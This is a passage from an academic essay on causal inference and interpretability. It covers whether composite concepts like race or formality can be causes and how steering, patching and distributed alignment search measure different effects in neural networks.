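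The test also depends on which variables someone lists. Suppose a text counts as formal if it has at least two of three marks: no contractions, no slang, and a proper greeting. A text with contractions can then be formal or informal, so formality and contractions pass the test as a pair. The set fails once the other two marks are added, because a text with all three marks cannot be informal. A researcher who checks only contractions might correctly report that formality changed while contractions stayed the same, and not notice that slang or the greeting changed. Race plausibly works this way too. A white man can be called Jamal, and Mossé and colleagues stress that changing one constituent need not change a person's race. The critics' argument therefore depends on the whole list of constituents.

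What a network stores about formality, unlike the formality of a text, need not obey the definition. If a network's activation is just (*K*, *S*), formality has no number of its own, and nobody can raise it without raising one of those two. Suppose another network also computes the total and stores it separately, so that its activation is (*K*, *S*, *F*). Ordinary texts produce only (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2), but a researcher can write in (0, 0, 2), which represents a perfectly formal text full of slang and contractions. The premise that one cannot set the concept alone is therefore false for the numbers this network stores.

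That changes the question instead of answering the objection, because the researcher has changed the network's record of the text's formality but not the formality itself. Suppose the network calculates its output, *K* + *S*, from the first two numbers and doesn't use the third. The output then follows the formality of the text perfectly for every text, yet patching the third number does nothing. If the network takes its output from the third number instead, the same patch has its full effect. The experiment is useful for finding out whether the network uses that stored total, but a null result would not show that formality makes no difference.

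Greiner and Rubin similarly replaced race with the perception of race. Mossé and colleagues object that the same problem remains, because perceptions of race are entangled with perceptions of names and education. In a network, whether the record of a concept is entangled with the records of its constituents depends on the network's particular numbers. The answer for the network with two numbers is the opposite of the answer for the one with three, and we can't determine which of them a real model resembles from a general argument about formality.

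### Variables that depend on each other by definition

Philosophers of mind have faced a version of this problem. Many of them hold that a decision is not identical to any brain state, but that it cannot change without some change in the brain. Baumgartner, in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, shows that Woodward's original definition of a cause then prevents decisions from causing actions. Under that definition, an intervention on the decision must not change any other cause that affects the action by a separate route. The brain state is such a cause, and nobody can change the decision without changing the brain state. No intervention on the decision is therefore possible, so the decision does not count as a cause of the action. The incoherence objection is similar, with race in place of the decision and race's constituents in place of the brain state.

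Woodward responded by changing the definition. In Baumgartner's reconstruction, *X* is a direct cause of *Y* if some intervention on *X* changes *Y* while all other variables stay fixed. The exceptions are variables related to *X* or *Y* by definition or by the kind of dependence that decisions have on brain states, which the intervention may change. Woodward argues that holding these fixed would be a mistake. For example, if a test of the effect of total cholesterol kept HDL and LDL constant, the total could never change. Likewise, drug trials compare a pill with no pill, and researchers don't try to vary the pill while keeping its chemistry the same. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, defends the general rule that an intervention on a higher-level variable also changes whatever realises it at the lower level, and that the realiser is not a confounder.

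Baumgartner doubts that the cholesterol case supports so much. Total cholesterol is just a sum, whereas the philosophers who wanted decisions to be causes insist that decisions are more than brain states. Something permissible for a sum may therefore not be permissible for decisions. A concept defined as *K* + *S* is clearly like total cholesterol. Politeness or race would be harder to classify, because nobody has a finished definition that reduces them to a list.

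If one accepts the exception, formality can be a cause, because the premise that a cause must be settable without directly setting any other variable is too strong. But the exception only allows constituents to change, and doesn't specify which ones a researcher should change or by how much.

### When the instruction is ambiguous

In Spirtes and Scheines's example, setting total cholesterol to medium gives a heart disease risk of 0.1 or 0.8, depending on whether HDL or LDL supplies the increase. They call such a manipulation ambiguous and consider how to report its effect. One can give the whole range of results, average them using prior probabilities for the different ways of doing the manipulation, or say "can't tell". One can also give a single number, but they consider this misleading without a warning.

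Ignoring the ambiguity can also hide an effect. In the example, HDL also causes another disease, called Disease 1. Its probability is 0.2 when HDL is low and 0.9 when HDL is high. If we treat every manipulation as unambiguous, we conclude from the observational data that changing total cholesterol has no effect on Disease 1. But raising total cholesterol by raising HDL would make the disease more likely. A method that allows for ambiguity returns "can't tell" instead.

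In their altered version of the example, both routes to medium carry the same risk of heart disease, but setting the total to medium still has two possible effects on Disease 1. Dong concludes that an intervention is well defined only relative to an outcome, so a variable that is useless as a cause in one study may be a good one in another.

According to Woodward, a higher-level variable causes an outcome only if the different ways of setting the variable to a given value have the same effect on that outcome. The molecules of a gas at a given temperature can be arranged in a vast number of ways, each of which takes more than 10²⁴ numbers to describe. Almost all of these arrangements lead to the same pressure in a given volume, so one can ignore the molecules and treat temperature as a cause of the pressure. Woodward's condition seems harsh for total cholesterol, which one could also call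 a cause with an indeterminate effect, but the choice of label matters little.

For the network that stores only (*K*, *S*), one can work out exactly when the realisations agree. Let its score be $w \cdot h$, and write formality as $f \cdot h$ with $f = (1, 1)$. A change $\delta$ to the activation raises formality by one unit if $f \cdot \delta = 1$, and it changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$. Any two such changes, $\delta$ and $\delta'$, satisfy

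$$f \cdot (\delta - \delta') = 0$$

so they differ only in a direction perpendicular to $f$. Their effects on the score differ by $w \cdot (\delta - \delta')$. This is zero for every pair only if $w$ is a multiple of $f$, which means that the score depends on the total and on nothing else about the parts.

With $w = (1, 1)$ the condition holds, and removing either the contractions or the slang adds 1 to the score. With $w = (1, -1)$, removing the contractions adds 1 and removing the slang subtracts 1. A researcher who then steers along the "formality direction" by adding $(0.5, 0.5)$ sees no change in the score and might well report that the network ignores formality, even though contractions and slang both affect the score strongly.

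Spirtes and Scheines note that the realisations in their altered example agree only if two probabilities are exactly equal, which nothing in the causal structure guarantees. Standard methods of causal discovery assume that such equalities don't occur, so Spirtes and Scheines had to relax that assumption to allow this one. In a network, agreement need not be a coincidence. If a layer computes a total and passes on only the total, the constituents can affect later layers only through that total. Training might well produce such layers for some concepts and not for others.

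### The concept and its constituents in separate models

Mossé and colleagues think both sides of the dispute about race unnecessarily assume that all the relevant variables belong in one causal model at one level of detail. They call this the Single-Level Assumption and propose using two models instead. The lower one contains the constituents and the outcome, and the higher one contains the concept and the outcome. Within each model, one can set any variable without directly setting the others. Changing the concept still requires changing its constituents, as it should, because the concept summarizes them.

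They begin with a bird trained to peck at anything red. It pecks at a crimson object both because the object is crimson and because the object is red. Crimson and scarlet are shades of red, and cyan and turquoise are shades of blue. Changing crimson to cyan in a detailed model, which distinguishes the shades, has the same effect on pecking as changing red to blue in a coarse model, which has only the two broader colors, so the two explanations are compatible.

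An alignment is the function that connects the models. Call it $\tau$. It takes each setting *v* of the constituents *V* to a value $\tau(v)$ of the concept *C*, and it may merge many settings into one or ignore some variables entirely. An alignment can be arbitrary, because any model can be aligned with any other. The substantive requirement is causal consistency. One should get the same result by intervening in the lower model and then translating upwards as by translating the intervention upwards and then carrying it out in the higher model. When both models have the same outcome *Y*, this amounts to

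$$P_{\text{low}}(Y \mid do(V = v)) = P_{\text{high}}(Y \mid do(C = \tau(v))) \quad \text{for every } v$$

If two settings *v* and *v′* correspond to the same value of the concept, the right-hand side is the same for both. Causal consistency therefore requires every way of realising a concept's value to have the same effect on the outcome. The bird example meets this requirement. Total cholesterol doesn't meet it with the original numbers, but does for heart disease with the altered ones.

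Exact consistency is demanding, so Mossé and colleagues also describe an approximate version, in which the average effect of the different realisations has to be very close to almost all of their individual effects. This excludes unrepresentative averages, such as an average of 0 when half of the realisations add 1 to a score and the other half subtract 1.

The loan network from earlier shows how the condition works for a correlated pair. It scores applicants from neighbourhood 0 as 0 and applicants from neighbourhood 1 as 1, whatever their group. If the higher-level concept is the group, so that $\tau(A, B) = A$, the settings (1, 0) and (1, 1) both count as group 1 but score 0 and 1, so the alignment is inconsistent. If the concept is the neighbourhood, so that $\tau(A, B) = B$, the alignment is perfectly consistent.

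This reply defeats the incoherence objection as a general argument against causal claims about composite concepts, because a causal model need not include both a concept and its constituents.

### Which change, and compared with what

Mossé and colleagues acknowledge two problems that the alignment does not solve. First, the ambiguity returns when the alignment is only approximately consistent. An experimenter can change the race that a résumé suggests by replacing "Greg" with "Jamal", or by replacing Harvard with Howard, and employers may react differently to each change. The experimenter then has to combine the different effects into one number. They argue that how to weight the effects, and how much inconsistency to tolerate, depend partly on what makes discrimination wrong. Second, they say it is an open and largely empirical question whether any plausible alignment for race is even roughly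 consistent across different settings.

Dividing the concept more finely can sometimes restore consistency. For gender, they suggest a variable with four values: men and women who conform to the norms for their gender, and men and women who don't. If employers treat the two groups of men very differently, a variable that merges them will be inconsistent, but the finer one may be consistent. "Medium" cholesterol could likewise become two values, one for each route. But each division makes the summary longer, and someone who keeps dividing will eventually be listing the constituents again.

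The other problem is the choice of contrast, and it would remain even if consistency were perfect. Changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on an otherwise identical résumé may compare a typical group of white applicants with a small and unusual group of Black applicants, or with a group that has no members. It is unclear why the difference between those groups should matter. Mossé and colleagues answer that an unusual group can be the right one if there is a reason for choosing it. For example, an auditor may believe that Black graduates of mostly white schools should get the same offers as their white classmates, and for that auditor the comparison is the right one. But to conclude that an employer does not discriminate, an auditor would have to check every contrast that matters.

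In their example, two actors, a man and a woman, apply for the same job, both wearing skirts. In a single model, holding the skirt fixed commits the auditor to the view that clothing is not part of gender, which is odd, since the experiment is interesting only because skirts are gendered. With two models, the auditor can count clothing as part of gender and still hold it fixed, to compare women who conform to gender norms with men who don't.

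To study formality in a network, a researcher might compare a legal letter with a text message, or a text message with a copy that has its contractions written out, which hardly anyone would send. The right comparison depends on the purpose. Predicting how a model will behave requires inputs like those it will get in use, while auditing it for unfair treatment requires the same moral choice that the auditor of employers has to make.

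### A known network and an unknown alignment

In some respects, a researcher who studies a network is much better off. As Geiger and colleagues note, a network's weights and activations already account for all of its behaviour. Researchers can therefore test causal consistency directly. Given an alignment, a researcher can take one input, realise the same value of the concept in a hundred different ways, and compare the outputs, which no clinical trial can do with one patient.

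Two assumptions that Mossé and colleagues need for résumé studies are also safer in networks. The first is that the résumé contains every attribute of the applicant that affects the decision to call. This is true for a language model that gets only a prompt, because nothing else about the applicant can reach it. The second is that the experiment does not alter the category under study. Kohler-Hausmann worried that sending enough résumés from Jamals into one city could change employers' idea of who is called Jamal. Mossé and colleagues reply that researchers can ignore this effect in small experiments. In a network, overwriting an activation during one run doesn't change the weights, so the next run starts from the same network.

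Researchers may be able to define some effects in networks that they cannot define in society. Dong suspects that nobody can isolate the direct effect of sex on the choice of a college subject while holding biases about sex fixed, because all the data come from a society with those biases. Inside a network, a researcher can at least try to hold an intermediate quantity fixed by patching it.

The alignment between a concept and its constituents is harder to establish for networks than for race. Theorists of race disagree, but they do offer lists of constituents. Mossé and colleagues cite one by Paul Taylor that includes appearance, ancestry, and social position as measured by things like employment, insurance and housing, and another by Charles Mills with seven criteria, including culture and self-identification. People can likewise argue about whether contractions make a text informal, because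 they know what contractions are. They have no such shared understanding of how a list of activations relates to formality, so a researcher has to propose the connection or have an algorithm learn it from examples.

Mossé and colleagues expect the right alignment for race to be mostly consistent, because it follows a real relation between race and its constituents. If the effects diverged greatly, they would suspect a mistake in the alignment. In a network, the same divergence could mean either that the alignment is wrong or that the network has no unified use for the concept, and the divergence alone does not show which.

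A successful search for a concept can also mislead. Suppose a researcher looks for "group" in the loan network, judges candidate alignments by their consistency, and accepts one that matches the applicants' recorded group 80% of the time. The neighbourhood alignment meets that standard, because *B* equals *A* for 80% of the applicants in each group, and its consistency is perfect. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that the network scores people by group. They could detect the error only by checking the 20% of applicants who live in the neighbourhood more common for the other group.

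## Choosing what to hold fixed

An auditor who changes "Greg" to "Jamal" on a résumé has to decide whether to change anything else. Most researchers keep the rest fixed because they think a credible experiment requires it. Leavitt (2026) disagrees in *Which Effect of Race?*, arguing that one randomised experiment can measure a family of race effects and that researchers have to choose among them based on what they want to know.

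His opening example is a 2010 French hiring study. Its researchers compared two applicants of Senegalese origin, one apparently Muslim and one apparently Christian, and found that employers responded less favourably to the Muslim applicant. This separates the effect of religion from that of origin. But the French public debate is mostly about Muslims of North African origin and Christians of European origin, and the experiment included neither group.

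### One experiment, several effects

Leavitt explains the family of effects with Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's example of the prosecutor and the arrest file. Let *i* be one decision about whether to file charges, *z* the race in the file (1 for Black, 0 for white), and *v* the other traits in it, such as the neighbourhood and the prior record. The prosecutor's response to a file is $y_i(z, v)$. Leavitt counts any difference $y_i(1, v) - y_i(0, v')$ as an effect of race, whether or not *v* and *v′* are the same.

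The all-else-equal effect keeps them the same:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{v}\,[\,y_i(1,v) - y_i(0,v)\,]\,\rho(v)$$

For each set of traits, we subtract the response to the white version of the file from the response to the Black version. We then average these differences over all sets of traits and all *N* decisions, using the same weights $\rho(v)$ for both races.

The within-group effect averages before it subtracts:

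$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\sum_{v} y_i(1,v)\,q_1(v) - \sum_{v} y_i(0,v)\,q_0(v)\Big]$$

Here $q_1(v)$ is how common the traits *v* are among Black arrestees, and $q_0(v)$ is how common they are among white arrestees. This effect is the average response to Black files, taken over the traits of Black arrestees, minus the average response to white files, taken over the traits of white arrestees. The two effects are equal if both groups have the same mix of traits, or if the traits make no difference to the average response.

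Mixed effects hold some traits fixed and let the others follow the group. Leavitt takes an example from health care. In 2002 the US Institute of Medicine excluded differences due to clinical need or patients' preferences from its definition of a racial disparity in care. Researchers who follow this definition give Black and white patients the same distribution of health, but let income and education differ between the groups as they do in the population. The weight on each combination is then

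$$\rho(v_{\text{fixed}})\; q_z(v_{\text{free}} \mid v_{\text{fixed}})$$

where health is the fixed part and social position is the free part.

One experiment is enough for all of these because, if every relevant combination of race and traits reaches some prosecutor, a researcher can calculate the average response to each combination and choose the weights separately. The usual way of randomising has two effects. It lets chance decide which prosecutor reads which file, and without this the comparison would confuse differences between files with differences between prosecutors. It also makes "Black" equally likely to appear in a file whatever the neighbourhood and record. Leavitt proves that the second effect is unnecessary for valid inference.

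Researchers tend to use whatever weights their study design implies. Leavitt cites a review of conjoint experiments, which are surveys that vary many attributes of a profile at once. In 88% of the articles, the researchers made every value of every attribute equally likely, and fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason for their choice in the main text.

### Josh Martin and Josué Martínez

Leavitt applies this to an experiment that Marques Zárate and two colleagues published in 2024. Hispanic adults in the United States heard a campaign speech by a fictional politician. A written introduction described him as either Josh Martin, who is White, or Josué Martínez, who is Latino. The speech was either entirely in English or included two sentences of Spanish, spoken with an American or a native accent. One actor made all the recordings, and listeners rated the politician on a scale from 0 to 1.

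Leavitt used only the two Spanish versions for his main comparison. He took his weights from 49 Anglo and 77 Hispanic real candidates for the US House of Representatives who ran advertisements in Spanish between 2010 and 2018.

| | American accent | Native accent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating of Josh Martin | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Mean rating of Josué Martínez | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Share of Anglo candidates | 96% | 4% |
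| Share of Hispanic candidates | 17% | 83% |

For the within-group effect, each politician gets the mix of accents typical of his own group. Martínez then averages 0.17 × 0.49 + 0.83 × 0.62, or about 0.60, and Martin averages about 0.50, so the effect is 0.10 (95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.15). For the all-else-equal effect, both politicians get the same mix, 48% American and 52% native, and the effect is −0.01 (from −0.05 to 0.03). Hispanic voters therefore show a preference for a Hispanic candidate only in the within-group effect.

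The table shows that the entire difference comes from the accent. Listeners liked Josh Martin as much as Josué Martínez when Josh spoke Spanish with a native accent. The 0.10 is therefore a preference for Hispanic candidates only if speaking native Spanish is part of being one; otherwise, it is a preference for good Spanish. Leavitt has some evidence that listeners do not separate language from ethnicity. Although the introduction called Josh Martin White, 35% of listeners took him to be Hispanic when he spoke Spanish with a native accent, compared with 8% when he spoke English.

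The finding of no preference also depends on leaving out the English speeches. Among people who heard those speeches, taking the politician to be Hispanic raised his rating by 0.14 (interval 0.08 to 0.20). An all-else-equal effect would also be positive if it gave the English speeches enough weight.

### A reply from the critics

The incoherence objection was that nobody can change race without also changing the traits that partly make it up. The within-group effect doesn't require separating them, because it is the effect of changing race and its associated traits together. Leavitt thinks that the critics, as well as Sen and Wasow, who describe race as a "bundle of sticks", wrongly assume that a causal effect has to hold everything else equal.

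He still needs "Black" and "white" to mean the same thing in every file, so he relies on real or presumed descent, which doesn't depend on where someone lives or whether they have a record. A white man arrested in Brownsville, a poor and mostly Black part of Brooklyn, is unusual but still white. Leavitt calls membership by descent the string that ties the sticks together.

Someone defending the objection could reply that prosecutors respond to more than descent. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point out that in Brownsville a Black arrestee is "expected" and a white one is not. If being white means something different to the prosecutor in each neighbourhood, then *z* = 0 stands for several treatments, and any average over neighbourhoods mixes them. This seems to be a bigger problem for the all-else-equal effect, because the within-group effect gives unusual files little weight.

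The defender has a better reply. The experiment shows the causal effect of replacing one bundle of traits with another, but this is an effect of *race* only because the researcher has decided which traits belong to the bundle and how common each should be. Leavitt acknowledges that his framework takes the list of traits as given. The defender could say that Leavitt has accepted Kohler-Hausmann's demand for a social and moral theory of the category, and only moved it to an earlier stage of the research.

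Leavitt answers that moral and social theory belong at the earlier stage, where they may determine which effect to measure. Measuring that effect is then an ordinary statistical task. This division is reasonable, and it defeats the claim that no effect of the whole category can be defined. But the campaign experiment supports the critics' narrower point that we cannot tell from the ratings alone whether the 0.10 is about ethnicity or about accents.

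### When one word changes several beliefs

Researchers who do want the all-else-equal effect may fail to get it, because readers fill in what a text leaves out. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, gave a name to the condition that such researchers need. Two versions of a text are information equivalent if they differ in what readers believe about the attribute under study and in nothing else that matters. Let *Z* be the version and $B_i$ be reader *i*'s beliefs about everything in the background. The condition is

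$$B_i(Z=1) = B_i(Z=0) \quad \text{for every reader } i$$

Random assignment does not guarantee that readers' beliefs about the background stay fixed. For example, readers know that democracies are more common in Europe than elsewhere, so when a text calls a country a democracy, they become more confident that it is European. Sensible readers will avoid such inferences only if they think the attribute is unrelated to the background, as if it had been assigned by lottery.

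Dafoe and colleagues tested this in July 2015 on 3,080 Americans, who read about an unnamed country developing nuclear weapons. Some read that it was a democracy and others that it was not. The researchers then asked them about ten background facts from ten years earlier, including the country's region, religion, wealth and trade. In the shortest version of the text, describing the country as a democracy shifted the average belief about all ten. Telling readers that the situation was general and not about any real country did not help.

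Specifying the country's trade, alliances and military strength reduced the differences on those points and on closely related ones, but readers still drew conclusions about region, religion and oil. Extra details can even strengthen such inferences. If a text places the country in the Middle East, the word "democracy" becomes a stronger clue to its religion. A text with enough details may also describe a country that readers find unbelievable, such as a Western European democracy that applies sharia in its criminal courts.

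The best results came from a story in which chance decided the outcome. A gunman shoots the president of a fragile democracy. In one version the president dies and the army takes over, and in the other the bullet hits his shoulder and the democracy survives.

Such a story is hard to imagine about race. The same researchers repeated a study of attitudes to welfare in which the applicant was called Emily or Latoya. When they added an assessment of the applicant as a worker, readers' beliefs about the two women's job history and criminal record became more alike, but their beliefs about whether each woman had grown up poor and would soon have another child still differed.

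Leavitt thinks information equivalence combines two demands. For readers who would assign Emily and Latoya the same race, any change the name makes to their other beliefs contaminates the estimate, because the resulting difference in their reactions has nothing to do with perceived race. For readers who perceive a different race, other beliefs that change at the same time only determine which effect the study measures. On this view, the different treatment of Emily and Latoya can still be an effect of perceived race, though not the effect with all else equal. But the effect measured then depends on what readers infer, so the researcher can't choose it and, without asking them, may not know which effect it is.

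### Zero or 0.6

In the loan network, the effect of changing an applicant's group depends on whether the neighbourhood is held fixed. The network's score equals *B*, the neighbourhood, which is 1 for 80% of the applicants in group 1 and 20% of those in group 0. If a file's group changes and its neighbourhood stays the same, the score doesn't change, so the all-else-equal effect is 0. If the neighbourhood changes with the group as it does among the applicants, the average score changes by 0.8 − 0.2, so the within-group effect is 0.6.

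Now suppose a researcher makes a steering vector by subtracting one group's average activation from the other's. The averages are (1.48, 0.64) for group 1 and (0.12, 0.16) for group 0, and the difference is

$$(1.36,\ 0.48) = a + 0.6\,b$$

Adding this to any file's activation raises the score by 1.25 × 0.48 = 0.6. (The 0.6 comes from the difference in neighbourhoods, 80% against 20%. The dot product of *a* and *b* is also 0.6 in this example, but that is a coincidence.) Adding *a* alone doesn't change the score.

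Both numbers are correct. The 0 shows that an applicant would get the same score if the file named the other group but the same neighbourhood. The 0.6 shows how much better applicants in group 1 do on average, given where the two groups live. It would be a mistake to report the 0.6 as proof that the network uses the applicant's group, or the 0 as proof that both groups get the same scores.

The within-group effect is also easier to find in a network than among employers. Leavitt distinguishes his effects from mere disparities because they compare how the same decision-maker responds to different files. This matters in society because a harsh prosecutor may work where most defendants are Black. But the loan network scores every file with the same weights, so its within-group effect is the gap between the two groups' average scores, which anyone can calculate without looking inside the network.

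Which of these effects does a given technique measure? It depends partly on the inputs.

A *minimal-pair patch* copies an activation between two inputs that differ in only one respect. If two loan files differ in group but list the same neighbourhood, their activations differ by *a* and the patch changes the score by 0, which is the all-else-equal effect. If the files omit the neighbourhood, the network might fill in a typical value, such as 0.8 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 0. The activations would then differ by *a* + 0.6*b*, and the patch would change the score by 0.6. The texts would still be a minimal pair, but they would not be information equivalent for this network. A language model given only a name could well make similar inferences.

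A *mean-difference vector* targets the within-group effect if each set of examples is representative of its group. If the researcher picks both sets to have the same mix of neighbourhoods, the difference is *a*, and the vector targets the all-else-equal effect. The choice of examples works like Leavitt's weights.

Steering gives the exact within-group effect only if the rest of the network is linear. Suppose the lender approves every file with a score above 0.7, and so approves 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0, a gap of 60 percentage points. Steering moves the scores in group 0 from 0 and 1 to 0.6 and 1.6, and the lender approves no additional files. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would approve every file in group 0, an increase of 80 points. Neither increase matches the 60-point gap, because steering puts these files into states that no real applicant produces.

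A *whole-activation patch* replaces the entire activation. If the researcher copies the activation of a random file from group 1 into the run of a random file from group 0, the score rises by 1 in 64% of cases, falls by 1 in 4% and stays the same in the rest. The average change is 0.6, which is the within-group effect. This method also gives the right answer for approvals, because every patched activation comes from a real file. But a single patch shows very little about the group, because it also copies everything else about the other applicant.

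### Stating the claim before testing it

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) think that interpretability researchers often leave such choices unstated. They want each study to specify its estimand (the exact quantity it sets out to measure), the interventions it allows, and what they call the equivalence class (the rival explanations that its evidence cannot distinguish).

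For the steering experiment on loan files, the estimand could be the within-group effect on the score, and the only intervention is adding *a* + 0.6*b*. Many different networks would respond identically:

| Rule for the score | Change after steering | Change after a minimal-pair patch |
|---|---|---|
| *B* | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.6 × *A* | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 × *A* + 0.5 × *B* | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Steering cannot distinguish a network that uses only the neighbourhood from one that uses only the group, but the minimal-pair patch separates all three rival hypotheses. A researcher who had listed those hypotheses in advance would have known to run the patch.

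If the honest examples in a data set are also the more formal ones, a feature that matches them could equally well be labeled "honesty" or "formality". Joshi and colleagues therefore assign a label to the combination of a feature and the examples used to find it.

They also sort claims by the three rungs of Pearl's causal ladder: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one. Their running example is a model that refuses harmful requests except when someone uses a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its refusals.

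| Rung | Question | What the evidence supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go together with refusal? | One can read refusal off this layer. | This layer computes refusal. |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations make the model refuse? | Changing them here affects refusal under the tested conditions. | This is *the* mechanism of refusal, or it will work on new jailbreaks. |
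| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model gave in, what change would have made it refuse? | This change would have made it refuse on this run. | The same change would work on other prompts. |

Probes belong on the lowest rung, and patching and steering on the middle one. Joshi and colleagues say that researchers often overstate the results of patching and steering. A steering vector that makes a model more polite lets its user control politeness, but the model itself may not use that direction as a variable for politeness. A patch that changes the output shows that the patched components are enough to change it, but other components might also be enough.

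Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable at present, because they require a causal model that specifies what stays fixed. This seems too pessimistic for claims about activations, because a researcher can repeat a run exactly, changing only one activation. They are right about claims about concepts. Whether the model would have refused a less formal version of the request depends on what else would have changed with the formality, which the weights do not determine.

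Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to see how common the problem is, and found that the wording of 53.5% suggested a higher rung than the method could support. Language models classified the claims, and seven of them agreed only moderately about how strong each claim was. The coding was strict. It counted "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, although many researchers use the word to mean only that a probe can recover the information, and gave no credit for hedges such as "may". When Joshi and colleagues disregarded the cases that rested only on conventional wording, the share fell to 47%. They present the figure as a measure of how readers could misunderstand the papers, and warn against using it as evidence that the findings are wrong.

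## Swapping a concept's value between two inputs

Before running an interchange intervention, researchers write their claim as a small program that lists the variables they think the network computes and how it combines them. They change one variable in the program to get a prediction, then swap part of an activation between two inputs to see whether the network behaves the same way.

### Two inputs, a program and a prediction

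Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain the method with a network that computes the logical "and" of two inputs, *p* and *q*. Each is 0 or 1, and the answer should be true only if both are 1. The proposed program copies *p* into a variable $V_1$ and *q* into a variable $V_2$, then answers "$V_1$ and $V_2$". The network has two neurons in the middle:

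$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q$$

The network outputs true if $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is above zero. This happens only for the input (1, 1), where the expression equals 0.08.

Does the first neuron hold $V_1$? The test has four steps.

1. Pick a base input, here (0, 1). The network answers false.
2. Pick a source input that will supply the new value, here (1, 1).
3. Run the program on the base, but take $V_1$ from the source. Both variables are now 1, so the program predicts true.
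4. Run the network on the source and save $h_1$, which is 0.60. Then run it on the base, replace $h_1$ with 0.60, and let it finish. The total is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network answers false.

The prediction fails, so the first neuron does not hold $V_1$. The middle layer rotates the two inputs by 20 degrees (0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and the sine), and undoing the rotation gives *p* as the first number and *q* as the second. If a researcher then swaps the first number and reapplies the rotation, the neurons become 0.60 and 1.28, the total is 0.08, and the network outputs true. So the middle layer does hold $V_1$, in a direction that runs across both neurons.

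Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the program's. The "and" network has 16 pairs of base and source. All 16 match when $V_1$ is assigned to the rotated direction, and 15 (94%) match when it is assigned to the first neuron, with the pair above as the only failure. The 94% is less impressive than it looks, because a network that always output false would score 75%, since the program predicts false for 12 of the 16 pairs.

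### Learning the rotation

In a large network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search, the method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, learns it from examples. The researcher chooses a layer, decides how many dimensions each variable gets, and freezes the network's weights. A swap then replaces the base activation with

$$\hat{h} = R^{-1}\big[(I - D)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + D\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big]$$

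Here *R* is the rotation. The matrix *D* keeps the dimensions that belong to the variable and sets the others to zero, and *I* − *D* does the opposite. The new activation takes the variable's dimensions from the source and everything else from the base, and $R^{-1}$ returns the result to the network's original coordinates.

Gradient descent adjusts *R*, and nothing else, to reduce the loss

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log p\,(c_k \mid x_k, \hat{h}_k)$$

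In example *k*, $x_k$ is the base input and $c_k$ is the counterfactual label, the answer the program gives after the same swap. The loss is low when the network assigns those answers a high probability. Researchers then measure accuracy, ideally on new pairs of inputs. A later version of the method, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many dimensions each variable needs.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried the search on a small network that compares two pairs of objects. The network should output true if both pairs match or if neither does. The obvious program checks each pair and then compares the two results. In the first layer, they found a rotation with 100% accuracy for this program, while the assignments of whole neurons they tried scored at most 73%. An alternative program that stores only the first object scored about 50%, or chance.

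Their other network was BERT, a language model they trained further to judge whether one sentence implies another. The two sentences differed in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car", and the program had a variable for whether the first word entails the second. Accuracy again reached 100%. But when they searched inside the subspace for that variable, they could split it into one part for each word with up to 98% accuracy. The network had stored the two words rather than the relation between them. In the network that compares pairs, a similar search inside the subspace for "the first pair matches" found no trace of the individual objects.

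This matters for any concept that is made up of or determined by other things. The first search gave a perfect score both to a network that had computed the relation and to one that had stored only the values needed to compute it. A second search was needed to distinguish them.

### What perfect accuracy would establish

According to *Causal Abstraction* by Geiger and colleagues, if the network and the program agree under every swap, the program is a constructive abstraction of the rotated network. Each variable in the program then has its own part of the activation, and replacing that part has exactly the effect that the program predicts. All sources with the same value of the variable must therefore lead to the same output, a property called causal consistency. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement between two models under matching interventions does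 not by itself establish where the network represents each variable. The assignment of parts to variables specifies this.

The condition must hold for every swap, which researchers can check in full only when there are few possible inputs. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand for the pair-matching task with three possible shapes. It has 81 possible inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of a base and one source, and 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources. A computer can check them all. For a language model, researchers can test only a sample, and the program may fail on some kind of input even when its average score is high.

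Even a complete test covers only the values that some input produces. It doesn't show what the network would do if an intervention such as steering pushed the variable's part of the activation to a value that no input produces. A perfect score also doesn't mean that the program is the only one that fits. In BERT, a program with a variable for negation and a program without one both reached 100%.

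### Where the labels come from

The counterfactual labels come from the researcher's program, not from observation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* defines such a label as the behaviour that would have occurred had one variable changed "and everything else remained the same". Anyone who trains a rotation on these labels therefore already assumes that the concept can change alone.

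The assumption is harmless for *p* and *q*. But a program is a set of equations that gives an answer for any combination of values. If it has separate variables for formality, contractions and slang, it will output a label even for an impossible text that is perfectly formal and full of contractions and slang. High accuracy would show that researchers can make the network follow the program, but not that the program describes a possible change in a text.

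Correlation causes a different problem. The loan network scores applicants only by neighbourhood, but this is visible only in the 20% of files where neighbourhood and group differ. A program that scores by group gets those files wrong, and a researcher who believes the program is correct might drop them as errors. Neighbourhood and group always match in the remaining files, so swapping the second number of the activation, which carries only the neighbourhood, changes the score just as the program predicts for the group, and accuracy is 100%.

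### Any program in any network

Distributed alignment search uses a rotation to find the variables, but the definition of causal abstraction allows other functions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map from activations to variables can be any invertible function. They proved that any program for a task then counts as an abstraction of any network that solves it, given five assumptions:

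- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all texts is.
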